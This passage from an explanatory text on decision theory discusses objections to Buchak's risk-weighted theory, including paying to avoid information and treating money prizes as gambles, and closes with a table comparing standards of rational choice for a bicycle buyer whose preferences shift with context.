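Critics of Buchak's theory object that people who follow it may pay to avoid information, although they would be better off refusing to pay and then making the same choice. According to Briggs (2015), Buchak replies in *Risk and Rationality* that the better series of choices is not available to someone who knows she will choose differently later, because people choose single acts, not whole series. This reply may show that the person is not irrational, but she still gains nothing from her payment.

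Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg also object that a sum of money is itself a gamble, since nobody knows how well they will live on it. When they replaced each prize in the Allais problem with a realistic spread of results, Buchak's formula no longer produced the usual choices. Buchak replies that her formula still produces them if a fortune mainly makes very bad lives less likely, and that people who consider the problem treat the prizes as final anyway. Her answer is reasonable for a thought experiment, but in practice her theory requires a person to look beyond the immediate prizes, which makes it harder to use within a bounded problem.

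Relaxing independence does not justify the bicycle buyer's change of preference between the website and the shop. Buchak's theory can justify many Allais choices, but this choice involves no risk, so the theory requires one ranking of X and Y, just as expected-utility theory does.

### The standards compared

The table applies each standard to the buyer, assuming that her weights keep changing with the context unless she decides to fix them.

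| Standard | What it demands | Can she meet it? | What protection it gives | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding dominated options | Reject an option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in one | Yes | She never buys Z | X or Y, and whether to keep exchanging them |
| Avoiding cycles | No series of strict preferences returns to its start | Yes in each place, but across both only if she leaves X and Y unranked | Every finite menu has an option to which she prefers nothing else | Which options to rank, and most choices between lotteries |
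| Unanimity | Prefer an option only if every utility function in the set agrees | Yes | Her preferences between lotteries fit together, and a rule about declined options prevents sure losses | X or Y |
| Objective and subjective rationality | Form a complete ranking that never contradicts the preferences she can justify | Yes, if the context may fill the gaps | She never acts against a preference she can justify | How cautious to be, and how to compare scores between contexts |
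| Consistency within a bounded problem | Satisfy all four axioms within a problem defined in advance | Yes, if she fixes her weights for that problem | She avoids conflicting trade-offs within the problem | Where the problem ends and which weights to use |
| Buchak's theory | Have a complete, transitive ranking that satisfies a weaker form of independence | No, unless she fixes her weights everywhere | She avoids cycles and dominated options, but may pay to avoid information | How much risk to accept |
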